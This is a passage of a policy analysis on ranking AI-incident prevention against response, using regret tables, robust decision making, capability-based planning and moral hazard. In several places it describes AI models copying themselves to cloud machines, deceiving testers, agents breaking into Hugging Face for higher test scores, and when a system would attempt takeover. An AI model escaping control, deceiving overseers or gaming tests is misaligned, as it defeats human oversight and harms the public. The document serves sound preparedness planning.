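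Letting people rate only what they know would improve individual answers but make the scores harder to compare. If AI specialists rated only testing and hospital managers rated only backup power, a difference in scores might mean only that one group rates more generously. The researchers would need some experts to rate both kinds of measures, to check whether the two groups use the scale the same way.

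## Ranking measures when probabilities are unknown

Averaging experts' probabilities helps little if some think an AI catastrophe is likely within a decade and others think it is practically impossible. Lempert, a researcher at RAND, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the possible futures are or how actions lead to consequences (Lempert, 2021). They may also disagree about how to value the outcomes. Planners can still compare measures, but they need methods that do not start from a forecast.

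### How the UK planned for influenza

The UK's pandemic planning before Covid-19 shows how a forecast can mislead. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, states that the government assessed pandemic influenza as the country's most significant emergency risk from 2005 onwards. Officials put its probability at 3 per cent a year because the twentieth century had three pandemics. Their "reasonable worst case" was 750,000 deaths.

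The assessments had only one other scenario for a new infectious disease, modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. In the 2019 edition, that scenario involved 200 deaths. Multiplying the influenza figures gives 22,500 deaths a year, although that treats every pandemic as the worst case. Even if the smaller outbreak happened every year, it would kill less than a hundredth as many people, so influenza would rank first however likely the smaller outbreak was.

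Neither scenario covered a virus other than influenza that spread as widely as influenza. Changing the probabilities could not have corrected this mistake in the list of scenarios. The 3 per cent may have been a good estimate, and a planner who tried 1 or 10 per cent instead would still have ranked influenza first. The experts who advised on the SARS-like scenario had called such an outbreak likely but warned that they could not estimate its likelihood or impact any further.

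The plans also assumed that nobody could stop influenza from spreading widely, so officials concentrated on coping with illness and death and did not build a system to test people, trace their contacts and isolate cases on a large scale. Hallett describes this as a failure to consider prevention. Under the sorting test, such a system would be a response measure if the top event is the virus's arrival in the country.

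Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessments, told the inquiry that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than it had. Every extra scenario does take staff time, but one more would have been enough here, and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses had already shown that it was plausible. Hallett recommends a wider range of scenarios and less weight on likelihood. The government has since added more general pandemic scenarios. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) includes a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, but still selects the most significant risks by likelihood and impact.

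### Robust decision making

Most analysts forecast first and then look for the best measure under the forecast, an approach Lempert calls "predict then act". Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, reverses the order. The aim is to find a measure that performs well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. An early account is RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, from 2003. The method has four steps:

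1. The planner proposes a measure and decides what would count as failure.
2. A computer model calculates how the measure performs in a large number of futures, without ranking them by likelihood.
3. The planner looks for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. The planner revises the measure to deal with those conditions and tests it again.

In the running example, the response programme counts as failing in any future where the prevention programme would have saved more. The planner varies two unknown numbers: the annual probability of the trillion-dollar catastrophe and the share of the resulting loss that the response programme would remove.

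| Share of the catastrophic loss that response removes | Response fails if the catastrophe's annual probability is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30% | never |

The failures occur when the catastrophe is fairly likely and the response team can do little to limit it. A revised programme could, for example, give the team physical switches that cut power to data centres. If the switches let the team remove 20 per cent of the catastrophic loss, response would fail only at probabilities above 1 in 1,000. The planner would then have to find out what the switches cost and run the test again. Officials can agree on where the programme is weak even if they disagree about the probability.

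Lempert (2016) describes a water-management study that tested strategies over 24,000 futures and judged them by 26 measures of performance, including water supply, energy and recreation. The analysts could use a simulation model their client already had. Planners have no comparable model of AI incidents, and running a model many times does not make up for what it leaves out. For example, the UK would still have had no plan for a coronavirus if it had simulated 24,000 versions of an influenza pandemic.

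### A regret table

Robust decision making requires a way to compare performance across futures. One common measure is regret, the gap between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. The table below compares prevention, response and an even split of the same budget. The trillion-dollar catastrophe cannot happen in the first future and has a probability of 0.2 per cent a year in the second.

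| Choice | Saved per year without the catastrophe | Saved per year with it | Regret without it | Regret with it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | $300m | $900m | $100m | $0 | $100m |
| Response | $400m | $400m | $0 | $500m | $500m |
| Even split | $320m | $620m | $80m | $280m | $280m |

The minimax regret rule picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest, which here is prevention. If the catastrophe turns out to be impossible, a government that chose prevention loses $100 million a year compared with the best choice. A government that chose response could lose $500 million a year.

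The even split does badly because, in the table, half the money buys half the effect. Suppose instead that the first half of the money buys two thirds of the effect. The split then saves $413 million without the catastrophe and $813 million with it, and its largest regret is only $87 million. Prevention's largest regret rises to $113 million because the split is now the best choice in the first future. Diminishing returns therefore make a mixture more attractive, but the split can be the better choice even without them. If the catastrophe's annual probability in the original table were 1 in 1,500, the split's largest regret would be $80 million, against $100 million for either programme alone.

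The result also depends on how much of the catastrophic loss the response programme can remove. If it removed 30 per cent, it would save $400 million in the first future and $1 billion in the second. That is more than prevention would save in either future, so the planner would not need a rule to choose between the two programmes. Under the minimax regret rule, response ranks above prevention if it removes just over 20 per cent of the catastrophic loss.

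Another rule, called max-min, picks the choice with the best worst case. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods for climate economics, describes it as often too conservative and minimax regret as an alternative. The max-min choice can also change depending on whether the planner looks at savings or at remaining losses. Response has the best worst case for savings, because it always saves $400 million. For remaining losses, the worst case is the future with the catastrophe, where prevention does better because it leaves $2.1 billion a year and response leaves $2.6 billion. Regret is the same either way because it measures only the difference between choices.

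A weakness of regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the ranking. Suppose a company offers an automated defence that would save $900 million a year on ordinary incidents but make the catastrophe 50 per cent more likely. Its regret in the second future is $1 billion, so the rule rejects it, but it also raises the best possible saving in the first future to $900 million. Prevention's largest regret is now $600 million and response's is still $500 million, so response ranks first. A planner should therefore remove unacceptable options before calculating regret.

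An analysis can use regret for some uncertainties and probabilities for others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds the best climate policy for each of 100 model structures, then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Within each structure, it uses expected values for the uncertain parameters. It leaves out probabilities only for which structure is correct, a question on which experts have no strong consensus. The regret table for AI likewise uses a 10 per cent probability for the ordinary incident in both futures but assigns no probability to the futures.

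### Capability-based planning for AI crises

A regret table needs an estimate of the dollars each measure would save, which few governments have for AI. Capability-based planning needs less data. Planners imagine many different crises and ask what the government would need to be able to do in each. Defence and homeland security planners already work this way, and in August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues published a version for AI.

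For example, an unreleased AI model might copy itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need, without knowing how likely the event is.

The selection of scenarios matters because it determines which capabilities look useful. Of the 15 planning scenarios behind an earlier US list of emergency capabilities, 12 concerned terrorism, and this skewed the list. Mengesha and colleagues therefore chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. They used four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they declared three axes with two positions each. The axes for loss of control are:

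- whether a few actors or many have the AI system
- whether the harm is tangible or intangible
- whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations, and the aim is to have a scenario for each. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, the most severe one was used.

A capability in this scheme is a function applied to a target. "Contain" is a function and "deployment" is a target, so one capability is to cut off an AI system that people are already using. Containing the computing hardware is a separate capability. Raters judge each capability in each scenario on three pass-or-fail criteria:

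- **Applicable:** the scenario creates a need for it.
- **Deployable:** a competent government could improvise it in time, without specific preparation.
- **Necessary:** it has no realistic substitute.

They also rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. Effectiveness runs from negligible to major, where major means the capability changes the course of the crisis. Side effects run from financial and operational costs alone to severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years after the government ends the measure.

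The government then chooses a decision rule. Under all five rules, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

| Decision rule | A capability passes in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It is applicable and at least partly effective, and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive-only | It has a major effect, and its side effects are not severe |
| Do-no-harm | It is at least partly effective and costs the government only money and effort |
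| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

"No-regret" has a looser meaning here than in the regret table. A capability can pass even if another would have done much more good for the same money, because the rule does not compare capabilities within a scenario.

### What the pilot found

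The full list has 65 capabilities, but the team had time to rate only 13, each at most twice. Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking. Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and joint international action, ranked highest under almost every rule. If a complete assessment confirmed this, a government could start on coordination before it had agreed on probabilities or on how much risk to accept. As cheap first steps, Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which contacts with laboratories, vendors and allied regulators would work in an emergency.

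The decisive-only rule was the exception. Under it, mobilising institutions passed in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed systems passed in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability. Mobilising institutions helps a little in many crises, while containment is decisive in a smaller number, so a government that counted only how often a capability helps would undervalue containment.

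The team's rating method may also have favoured coordination. When judging a capability, raters assumed that the capabilities that normally come before it were missing and that those that follow it were in place. They therefore rated coordination as if the coordinating agency had containment tools, which a real agency might not have.

Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that one gap could defeat the whole response. Even if a government had all 12 and each worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 54 per cent of the time. If one gap would defeat the response, a government that could afford only six of the 12 might gain almost nothing against loss of control, and would do better to spend the money on prevention or on other kinds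 of incidents. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the raters could only mark a capability as necessary or not. In practice, a missing capability might weaken the response without defeating it.

Governments would also find it hardest to improvise a response to loss of control and concentration of power. The gap between what was needed and what a government could put together in time was 62 per cent and 57 per cent respectively, compared with 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. Health services and cybersecurity agencies already have staff and procedures for the last two, while few institutions have handled anything like the first two.

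Mengesha and colleagues treat their specific ranking as tentative. They call the collection of ratings underpowered and note that, where no government has tried something, judgements about whether one could do it are informed guesses. Their method identifies the capabilities that crises demand, but does not assess which of these any particular country already has. The ratings also give only a rough order of capabilities. They do not show how to divide a budget, because they include no estimates of how much harm an additional dollar would avert.

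### Whether the ranking includes prevention

The pilot mostly ranks response capabilities against each other. Its functions follow the phases of incident response, and in its scenarios, a crisis occurs. Detection, verification, monitoring and the hardening of deployed systems are partial exceptions. Raters assumed that a government would have a reason to use these functions as soon as somebody decided on a risky action, before anything had failed. If hardening then stops the failure, it counts as prevention under the sorting test.

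But the scores cannot reflect how much a measure reduces the likelihood of a crisis. A planner could try to include stricter testing by starting each scenario before the model's release and asking whether the tests would have stopped the release. Suppose testing would prevent the crisis in 10 scenarios, and a containment team would halve the harm in 20. The two would be equally valuable only if all the scenarios were equally likely and equally harmful. To compare them properly, the planner would have to judge how likely each scenario is, which the method was meant to avoid.

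In one scenario in the pilot, about a race to develop advanced AI, no capability was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either the list of capabilities has a gap or the problem does not call for an emergency response. In the second case, a planner should look for ways to prevent the problem.

An earlier study of US preparedness, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), focuses more on prevention. It considers how the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three threats: an AI system that escapes control after speeding up AI research, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The recommendations include preventive measures, such as protecting weights and placing auditors inside AI companies, and response measures, such as hotlines and emergency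 drills. Wasil and colleagues did not rank the recommendations, and they chose the three scenarios by hand.

### Plans that change when conditions change

A planner who cannot predict the future can still decide in advance how to react to it. An adaptive plan combines a few immediate actions with signposts, which are observable conditions under which the planner will do more, do less or change course. The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit describes a related idea, the adaptation tipping point, which is the amount of change that existing infrastructure and plans can handle. For example, if a containment team can handle ten agent break-ins a month, its tipping point is ten. The signpost has to be lower, perhaps six, so the government has time to hire and train more people before the team reaches its limit.

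Chatham House, a British policy institute, proposed in March 2026 that governments prepare emergency powers for AI crises that take effect automatically under defined conditions, with judicial limits to prevent misuse. It also recommends drafting international agreements before they are needed. A US-led amendment to phase down certain greenhouse gases was ready years before countries adopted it at Kigali in 2016. A draft treaty takes little effort to keep ready and can save months of negotiation in a crisis.

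Preparations like these have option value, the benefit of being able to act later, when more is known. In the earlier example, hardening hospitals costs $1 billion and saves $700 million per incident. Suppose incidents happen either once every 50 years or once every five years, and the government will learn which from near misses after two years. By then every country may want generators and other equipment, and delivery will take four years. The government can pay $50 million to reserve delivery within one year. The table shows undiscounted costs and savings over the next 20 years.

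| Choice | Net benefit if incidents are rare | Net benefit if incidents are frequent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | −$720m | $1,800m | $720m |
| Reserve now, buy if the signpost is reached | −$50m | $1,330m | $470m |
| Wait, and join the queue if the signpost is reached | $0 | $960m | $840m |

The reservation has the smallest maximum regret. Compared with waiting, it costs $50 million if incidents are rare and gains $370 million if they are frequent, so it is better than waiting if the chance of frequent incidents is above about 12 per cent. The reservation is valuable only if near misses soon show whether incidents are frequent. If that took five years, its largest regret would rise to $890 million and buying now would be better.

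Prevention can have option value too. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer that waits a year keeps the choice open. The same reasoning favours model-testing laboratories that can expand when models become more dangerous.

Signposts are useful only if someone has to act on them. OpenAI's staff had a warning two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but no criterion for acting on it. Developers have set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these thresholds differ considerably between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. A company can also rewrite its commitments. Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals.

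No adaptive plan can help with a catastrophe that gives no warning or spreads faster than the government can expand its capacity to respond. Planners have to fund prevention or standing response capacity for those events beforehand.

### Probabilities hidden in the choice of scenarios

Critics can object that these methods hide probabilities rather than remove them. If a planner counts every scenario equally, each kind of scenario is weighted by how many of that kind are on the list. In the regret table, prevention is better in the future with the catastrophe, and response is better in the one without it. If the planner adds three more futures without the catastrophe, each with a slightly different number of ordinary incidents, response is better in four futures out of five, although nobody has learned anything new about how likely the catastrophe is.

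The minimax regret rule is less sensitive to this kind of padding, because near-copies of a future barely change the largest regret. But it depends heavily on the most extreme future in the table. If the planner puts the catastrophe's annual probability at 0.05 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, the largest regret for response falls from $500 million to $50 million and response ranks first. Prevention ranks first only if the table includes a future where that probability is above 0.08 per cent. The planner therefore still makes a judgement about probability when deciding which futures are plausible enough to include.

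Mengesha and colleagues accept the objection. They call unweighted counting "a stance and not neutrality", and acknowledge that another team would have chosen different classes and axes. Their scenarios also lean towards rapid progress in AI. Every scenario was possible in at least two of the five possible worlds of 2030 that the UK government published, but most did not fit the world with the slowest progress. They argue that declaring the axes makes the bias visible, whereas adding weights would bring back the forecasts that experts cannot agree on.

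A planner can partly answer the objection by calculating which weights would change the ranking. If w is the weight on the future with the catastrophe, prevention saves an average of $300 million + w × $600 million, and response saves $400 million. Prevention saves more when w is greater than one sixth, so officials only need to agree on whether w is above or below that value.

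## Arguments for putting prevention or response first

Officials have to set a budget even when they cannot agree on how likely a catastrophe is, and many rely on general arguments for favoring either prevention or response. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed serious AI incidents at a closed meeting in London. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, some wanted governments to impose requirements before any harm occurs, while others preferred to build response capacity step by step, using evidence from actual incidents.

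Most people who favour response argue that the next dollar would do more good there, not that response matters more than prevention. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts that prevention comes first in expected-value calculations for existential risk. But even 99 per cent reliable prevention would let some failures through, and Mengesha argues that this changes where additional effort does the most good.

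### Harm that nobody can undo

The best-known argument for prevention has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI incidents would do severe and permanent harm.
2. Responders start work only after an incident has begun, so they cannot undo that harm.
3. Planners should therefore pay to prevent such incidents before they pay to respond to them.

The experts in London who favoured precaution made a similar argument. Their opponents replied that precautionary rules are burdensome and speculative, and that governments struggle to sustain them once critics call them "overreach". That reply is about the drawbacks of prevention and does not refute either premise.

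The first premise is hard to deny. Gruetzemacher points out that a permanent loss of control need not kill everyone and could instead leave people marginalised in a bad future they can't escape. But permanence alone proves little, because permanent harm can also be small. If an agent deletes a sports club's only membership list, it does permanent damage worth a few hundred dollars.

The second premise is weaker, because some time may pass between the top event and the permanent harm. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which a capable AI system has escaped but has not yet built up spare copies and still depends on machines that people can identify. Responders who cut off those machines in time would avert the permanent loss. Supporters of prevention can answer that the window may close before anyone notices the escape. The Future Society warns that detection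 followed by response may be inadequate for serious incidents, however fast the detection. The argument depends on how long the window would stay open, which neither source estimates.

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only measures that make permanent harm less likely. It could strongly support a physical switch that cuts power to a data centre, which is a response measure, but it doesn't support a filter against fraudulent emails, even though that is prevention.

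### Fast or hostile systems

A related argument is that response fails when harm spreads too quickly or when an adversary works against responders. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a damaging process can grow into a global catastrophe only if it impedes the response or has too much momentum for people to stop. A hostile AI system might meet both conditions.

Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company builds a model that speeds up its AI research tenfold. The model can tell when it is being tested and is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. Tests show dangerous capabilities, but the company keeps using the model internally because it fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it.

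Prevention fails before response does in this scenario. A system that can deceive a containment team can probably deceive testers too, so its ability to deceive weakens the case for spending on either prevention or response. Supporters of prevention can reply that the developer has the advantage before an escape, because it controls the machines and the network and can repeat a test thousands of times, while responders may control very little after one. But this advantage helps only if the developer is willing to use it, and the company in the scenario was unwilling.

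Response can also depend on earlier prevention. Wasil and colleagues warn that the theft of a powerful model's weights could seriously undermine the government's ability to respond. In the running example, the response programme saves $400 million a year. If it saved nothing after a theft, and there were a 20 per cent chance of theft, protecting the weights perfectly would add $80 million a year to the value of response, not counting any misuse it prevented.

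### The hierarchy of controls

Supporters of prevention also appeal to workplace safety, where specialists rank ways of dealing with a hazard in a fixed order. *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US public health agency CDC, lists five levels and advises employers to work from the top down. The right-hand column of the table below adds possible counterparts for an AI agent in a hospital.

| Level | Workplace example | Possible AI counterpart |
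|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Do without the agent |
| Substitution | Replace solvent-based ink with plant-based ink | Use an agent that can read records but not change them |
| Engineering controls | Barriers and ventilation | Network walls that the agent cannot alter |
| Administrative controls | Training, rest breaks, restricted areas | A rule that staff approve risky actions |
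| Personal protective equipment | Hard hats and respirators | Backups that each ward has to make for itself |

The hierarchy of controls ranks prevention above response at its two ends, but not always in between. Removing the hazard comes first, and a hard hat, which limits the injury from a falling object, comes last. A mechanism that automatically disconnects an agent after it leaves its scope is a response measure and an engineering control. It ranks above a rule that staff review the agent's plans beforehand, which is a preventive measure but an administrative control.

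CDC explains the order of its hierarchy of controls mainly by reliability. The top three levels work better because they require little human effort, whereas administrative controls and protective equipment require constant effort from workers and supervisors. Someone planning AI safety measures who accepts this reasoning should prefer automatic measures to those that rely on vigilance, whether they prevent incidents or limit their harm.

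Cost is a smaller part of the argument and depends on timing. According to the CDC, engineering controls often cost more at first and less to run. The CDC also says that elimination and substitution may be the cheapest options while engineers are still designing a process, but can be the hardest to introduce into an existing one. A developer can therefore withhold a dangerous tool from an agent quite cheaply before launch, but withdrawing it costs far more after thousands of companies have built their work around it.

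A hierarchy that ranks measures by reliability is not enough to decide how to divide a budget. If an agent's mistakes cost a hospital $100 million a year, an isolated network that prevented 95 per cent of the losses and cost $95 million a year would have no net benefit. An approval rule that prevented half the losses and cost $10 million a year would be less reliable but have a net benefit of $40 million a year. The hierarchy suits an employer who must bring a hazard down to a safe level. If the hospital had to keep losses below $10 million a year, only the network would meet that limit.

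CDC also requires employers to provide protective equipment while they develop better controls. Under the same rule for AI, a planner who ranks prevention first would still buy backups now if reliable safeguards were years away.

### When the hazard is also the product

Removing an AI hazard often removes what users wanted as well, whereas a printer who switches to plant-based ink can still print the same newspaper. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of blocking a model's knowledge of virology, which might hinder a bioterrorist but also students and scientists trying to fight disease.

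A planner has to examine the lower levels of the hierarchy before deciding whether to use the top one, elimination. For example, an agent service might be worth $500 million a year to its users and cause expected losses of $600 million a year. Eliminating it would be better than leaving it unchanged. But if access limits and backups costing $50 million a year would halve the losses, keeping the service would be worth a net $150 million a year.

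The result changes if the service also has a 0.2 per cent annual chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe, which adds $2 billion to the expected annual loss. The service would then not be worth keeping even if the other measures halved that added loss. So the case for elimination is strongest where the possible harm far exceeds the benefits and measures lower in the hierarchy would do little to reduce that harm.

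The CDC warns that replacing a hazard can also create a new one. If a hospital replaces a hosted model with one it runs itself, it no longer depends on the supplier, but the supplier can't suspend the model in an emergency.

A factory that stops using a solvent protects its own workers whatever its competitors do, but an AI developer that declines to build a dangerous capability removes the hazard only if nobody else builds it.

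### More developers, weaker controls

Bernardi and colleagues start from this point in arguing for adaptation, their term for measures that work after a capability has spread. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The cost of training a model to a given level of performance keeps falling.
2. More and more organisations will therefore be able to build potentially dangerous models.
3. Controls on developers work only if they reach nearly all of these organisations, and supervising ever smaller ones would be both impractical and undesirable.
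4. Society should therefore rely less on such controls alone and adapt more.

Their evidence for the first two premises comes from language models. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3's training required.

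The third premise holds for controls that apply to every model above a fixed level of ability. Bernardi and colleagues concede that controls aimed only at the most advanced models at any given time may stay feasible, because fewer developers can build them. Regulators could then delay each new danger but not stop it from spreading later. Bernardi and colleagues also point out that safeguards vary between developers. Mistral, a French company, releases some of its models without safeguards so that users can test their own moderation.

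The conclusion is about controls on developers, which are only one kind of prevention. A bank that repairs a flaw in its software, for example, makes a break-in less likely whether the attacker's model came from a large company or a private computer.

The spread of AI can make response a much better investment compared with testing. In the running example, leaving the catastrophe aside, if developers outside the reach of the rules add another 10 percentage points to the annual probability of an incident, the expected loss doubles to $2 billion. The testing programme still averts three percentage points and saves $300 million. The response programme now saves $800 million instead of $400 million, provided that the team can cope with twice as many incidents.

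### Whether neglect means a high return

Several writers argue for response because few people have worked on it. Wasil and colleagues observed in 2024 that the US National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risk. Mengesha finds that developers' safety policies concentrate on tests, release decisions and limits on use, and contain little about how companies and governments would coordinate after a failure. The Future Society found that many organisations have response plans but have never tested them. Some staff trained so long ago that they no longer remember the procedures.

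A small budget for response doesn't by itself show that more spending would do much good, because there may be little worth buying. If spending has diminishing returns, the first dollars in a neglected area do the most good, but even that could be very little. If governments have spent almost nothing on response, the first $100 million a year might remove 40 per cent of the harm from ordinary incidents and save $400 million. But if incidents move too fast for any response team, the same money might remove only 1 per cent and save $10 million.

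Mengesha gives a reason why response to AI incidents may be underfunded. Response capacity is a public good, meaning many people benefit from it whether or not they pay. The costs fall on those who maintain standby capacity or slow down their own work, so each company prefers to let others pay. Companies also resist publishing fixed triggers for action because these would limit their managers' discretion. If response lacks money for these reasons, its neglect is not evidence that it would work badly.

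The same reasoning applies to prevention. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes free-riding on safety investment in general. Each developer benefits when its rivals are careful and would rather they paid for safety. Free-riding may explain why society spends too little on both prevention and response, but it does not show which is more underfunded.

Mengesha's evidence is also about published policies and research rather than budgets, so prevention may get more attention in those documents and still lack money for inspectors. Response has probably become less neglected since 2024, given California's proposed shutdown powers and OpenAI's new targets for its own staff.

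The most convincing argument for cheap measures is that they have been neglected. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file their plans for responding to given scenarios. A reviewing body would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A minimal version needs a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. If it cost $5 million a year, it would break even in the running example by cutting the harm from ordinary incidents by half a per cent. A standing team that costs $100 million a year would have to cut that harm by 10 per cent to break even.

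### One capacity for many threats

The earlier calculations allowed for the fact that backup power and emergency staff can help with storms and cyberattacks as well as AI incidents. *Extinction of the human species* extends this idea to unforeseen dangers, suggesting that a civilisation that avoids or handles the known catastrophic threats will have more resources, better coordination and more foresight when it meets an unknown one. This supports prevention as much as response, because avoiding a nuclear war also preserves those resources.

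Research on whole countries and regions partly supports the idea that the same strengths help against many different threats. *No Place to Hide?* reviews which places could best withstand nuclear war, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, large cyberattacks, solar storms, pandemics and electromagnetic pulses. It finds that some advantages recur across these threats, especially isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised systems. But many of these advantages conflict, and no place is resilient to everything. Australia withstands the widest range of threats but would still depend on trade.

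Measures for responding to AI incidents can create new risks. A remote switch that lets officials cut power to many data centres at once would help against a spreading AI system, but an attacker who took over the switch could use it to cause a widespread outage. Planners should therefore weigh the uses of such measures against the risks they create.

### Political ease

Gruetzemacher calls resilience "politically tractable" because it requires neither a slowdown in AI development, as a pause would, nor a technical breakthrough, as alignment would. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly presents incident readiness as a way for the US government to manage AI risks without onerous regulation.

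The comparison should include how politically easy each measure is to adopt, since a measure that no legislature adopts has no benefit. In the running example with the catastrophe, prevention is worth $900 million a year and response $400 million. If prevention had a 30 per cent chance of adoption and response a 70 per cent chance, their expected values would be $270 million and $280 million a year. A small change in these probabilities can reverse the ranking. With a 32 per cent chance of adoption, prevention would be worth $288 million a year, more than response.

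But not all response measures are easy to adopt. Gruetzemacher thinks that governments could introduce automatic circuit-breakers with little political difficulty, but that preparing the graduated measures for hostile systems would be politically hard. The paper also describes food as the easiest place to begin, yet says no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe, so a measure may lack advocates even when nobody objects to it.

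Elections can weaken both prevention and response. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that new leaders often disrupt safety policies because they put competitiveness first. A new government can repeal a testing rule or close a response team in a single budget, but hospitals keep the generators its predecessor installed. A planner who expects such reversals has some reason to favour equipment that lasts.

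### How better response may encourage risk

The amount of response may affect the amount of prevention, because people may take more risks when someone else limits the consequences. Economists call this moral hazard.

The response programme cuts the loss from ordinary incidents by 40 per cent, but it would save nothing if developers became careless enough to make those incidents two thirds more frequent. If the catastrophe also became more likely, a rise of just over 15 per cent in both would cancel the saving, because the programme does nothing about the catastrophe.

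Regulators, as well as developers, might take more risks. Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation partly because it could make the open release of models safer and so more acceptable. If regulators then allow more open releases, a planner who assumed that the spread of AI would stay the same will have overestimated how much adaptation reduces harm. The extra releases also bring innovation and outside scrutiny, so the change could still be worthwhile. However, much of the harm could fall on people unconnected to the developers, who would receive much of the benefit.

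CNAS argues that a well-practised response would stop individual setbacks from causing a panic that could delay American AI by years, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power. That is an advantage if the panic would be excessive, but fear of such a backlash may also give developers a reason to be careful.

These effects follow from incentives, but neither Bernardi and colleagues' case for adaptation nor CNAS's case for readiness establishes how large they are. The incidents of 2026 don't show this either, because nobody can see how the same developers would have behaved with a stronger response team. A government could reduce the problem by charging developers for the team, with higher fees for those whose systems cause more incidents. Mengesha suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when one of its declared triggers was met.

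### Whether containment deters

Better response measures could also make incidents rarer. Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment would deter hostile AI systems, because a system planning to take control would be less sure of success. Resilience helps make the threat of containment credible, since officials are more likely to order a shutdown if the country can survive it.

Lowering the chance that a takeover attempt will succeed deters an AI system only if the system has something to lose. Suppose a system values staying in service at 20 per cent of what a successful takeover would be worth to it, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. It will try only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent, so cutting that chance from 30 to 10 per cent deters it. A system that expects its developer to replace it next week has almost nothing to lose and might try at 10 per cent.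 Gruetzemacher acknowledges that systems facing replacement may take significant risks.

A deterred system might wait until it is stronger. Governments would also have to reveal enough of their plans to be believed, which could help an adversary prepare. Deterrence cannot prevent accidents, and it probably would not stop agents like those that broke into Hugging Face for a better test score. Gruetzemacher offers no experiment or past case showing that containment has deterred an AI system, so a planner should not yet count deterrence as a benefit when budgeting.

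### Complacency and the appeal of relief

Successful prevention can weaken response. If serious incidents become rare, teams get less practice and ministers see less reason to fund them. In the running example, excluding the catastrophe, free prevention would be worth adding unless complacency cut the share of harm the team removes from each incident from 40 per cent to 14. That would be a severe decline, but a team that sees one incident in 14 years could suffer it. The Future Society points to aviation and nuclear power, where regular exercises are compulsory, and warns that AI procedures become obsolete quickly as models improve.

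Response plans can also breed complacency. Mengesha warns that participants in the proposed registry might treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation, or file detailed plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out. Complacency or the lack of any criterion for stopping could equally well explain OpenAI's decision to let a flagged test continue on 27 June 2026, and one case is not enough to establish whether a record of successful prevention makes people careless.

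There is better evidence on how voters influence disaster budgets. Healy and Malhotra's study of US elections found that voters rewarded relief after a disaster but not preparedness before one. This suggests that testing laboratories and containment teams will both lose money to compensation and repairs, since voters are no more likely to notice a containment team waiting for an incident than a testing laboratory. People sometimes cite the finding to explain why governments neglect prevention, but it also applies to response capacity that must be built in advance. A government that boasts of its spending on "response" may therefore have bought little of that capacity. Whether voters would treat AI incidents like floods is unknown.

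### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact. One is how fast harm grows after the top event. Someone who expects it to double every six hours will think a team has time to act, unlike someone who expects it to double every 30 minutes. The incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about how fast harm would grow from a system that resists shutdown.

People also disagree about how much of the worst losses responders could avert. That depends partly on how fast they act, and also on whether officials could find the right machines, cut them off lawfully and keep hospitals running in the meantime.

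Governments may be unable to enforce preventive rules. The Future Society reports that AI safety institutes have the most technical expertise but cannot compel developers to cooperate. Regulators that do have such powers often lack the expertise to use them. Voluntary restraint may not make up for weak enforcement. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

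The second and third questions can be combined in the running example. Prevention saves $900 million a year if the testing rules cover every source of risk, and proportionally less if they cover only some. Response saves $400 million, plus $20 million for each percentage point of the catastrophic loss it averts.

| Share of the risk that the rules reach | Response ranks first if it averts more than |
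|---|---|
| 100% | 25% of the catastrophic loss |
| 80% | 16% |
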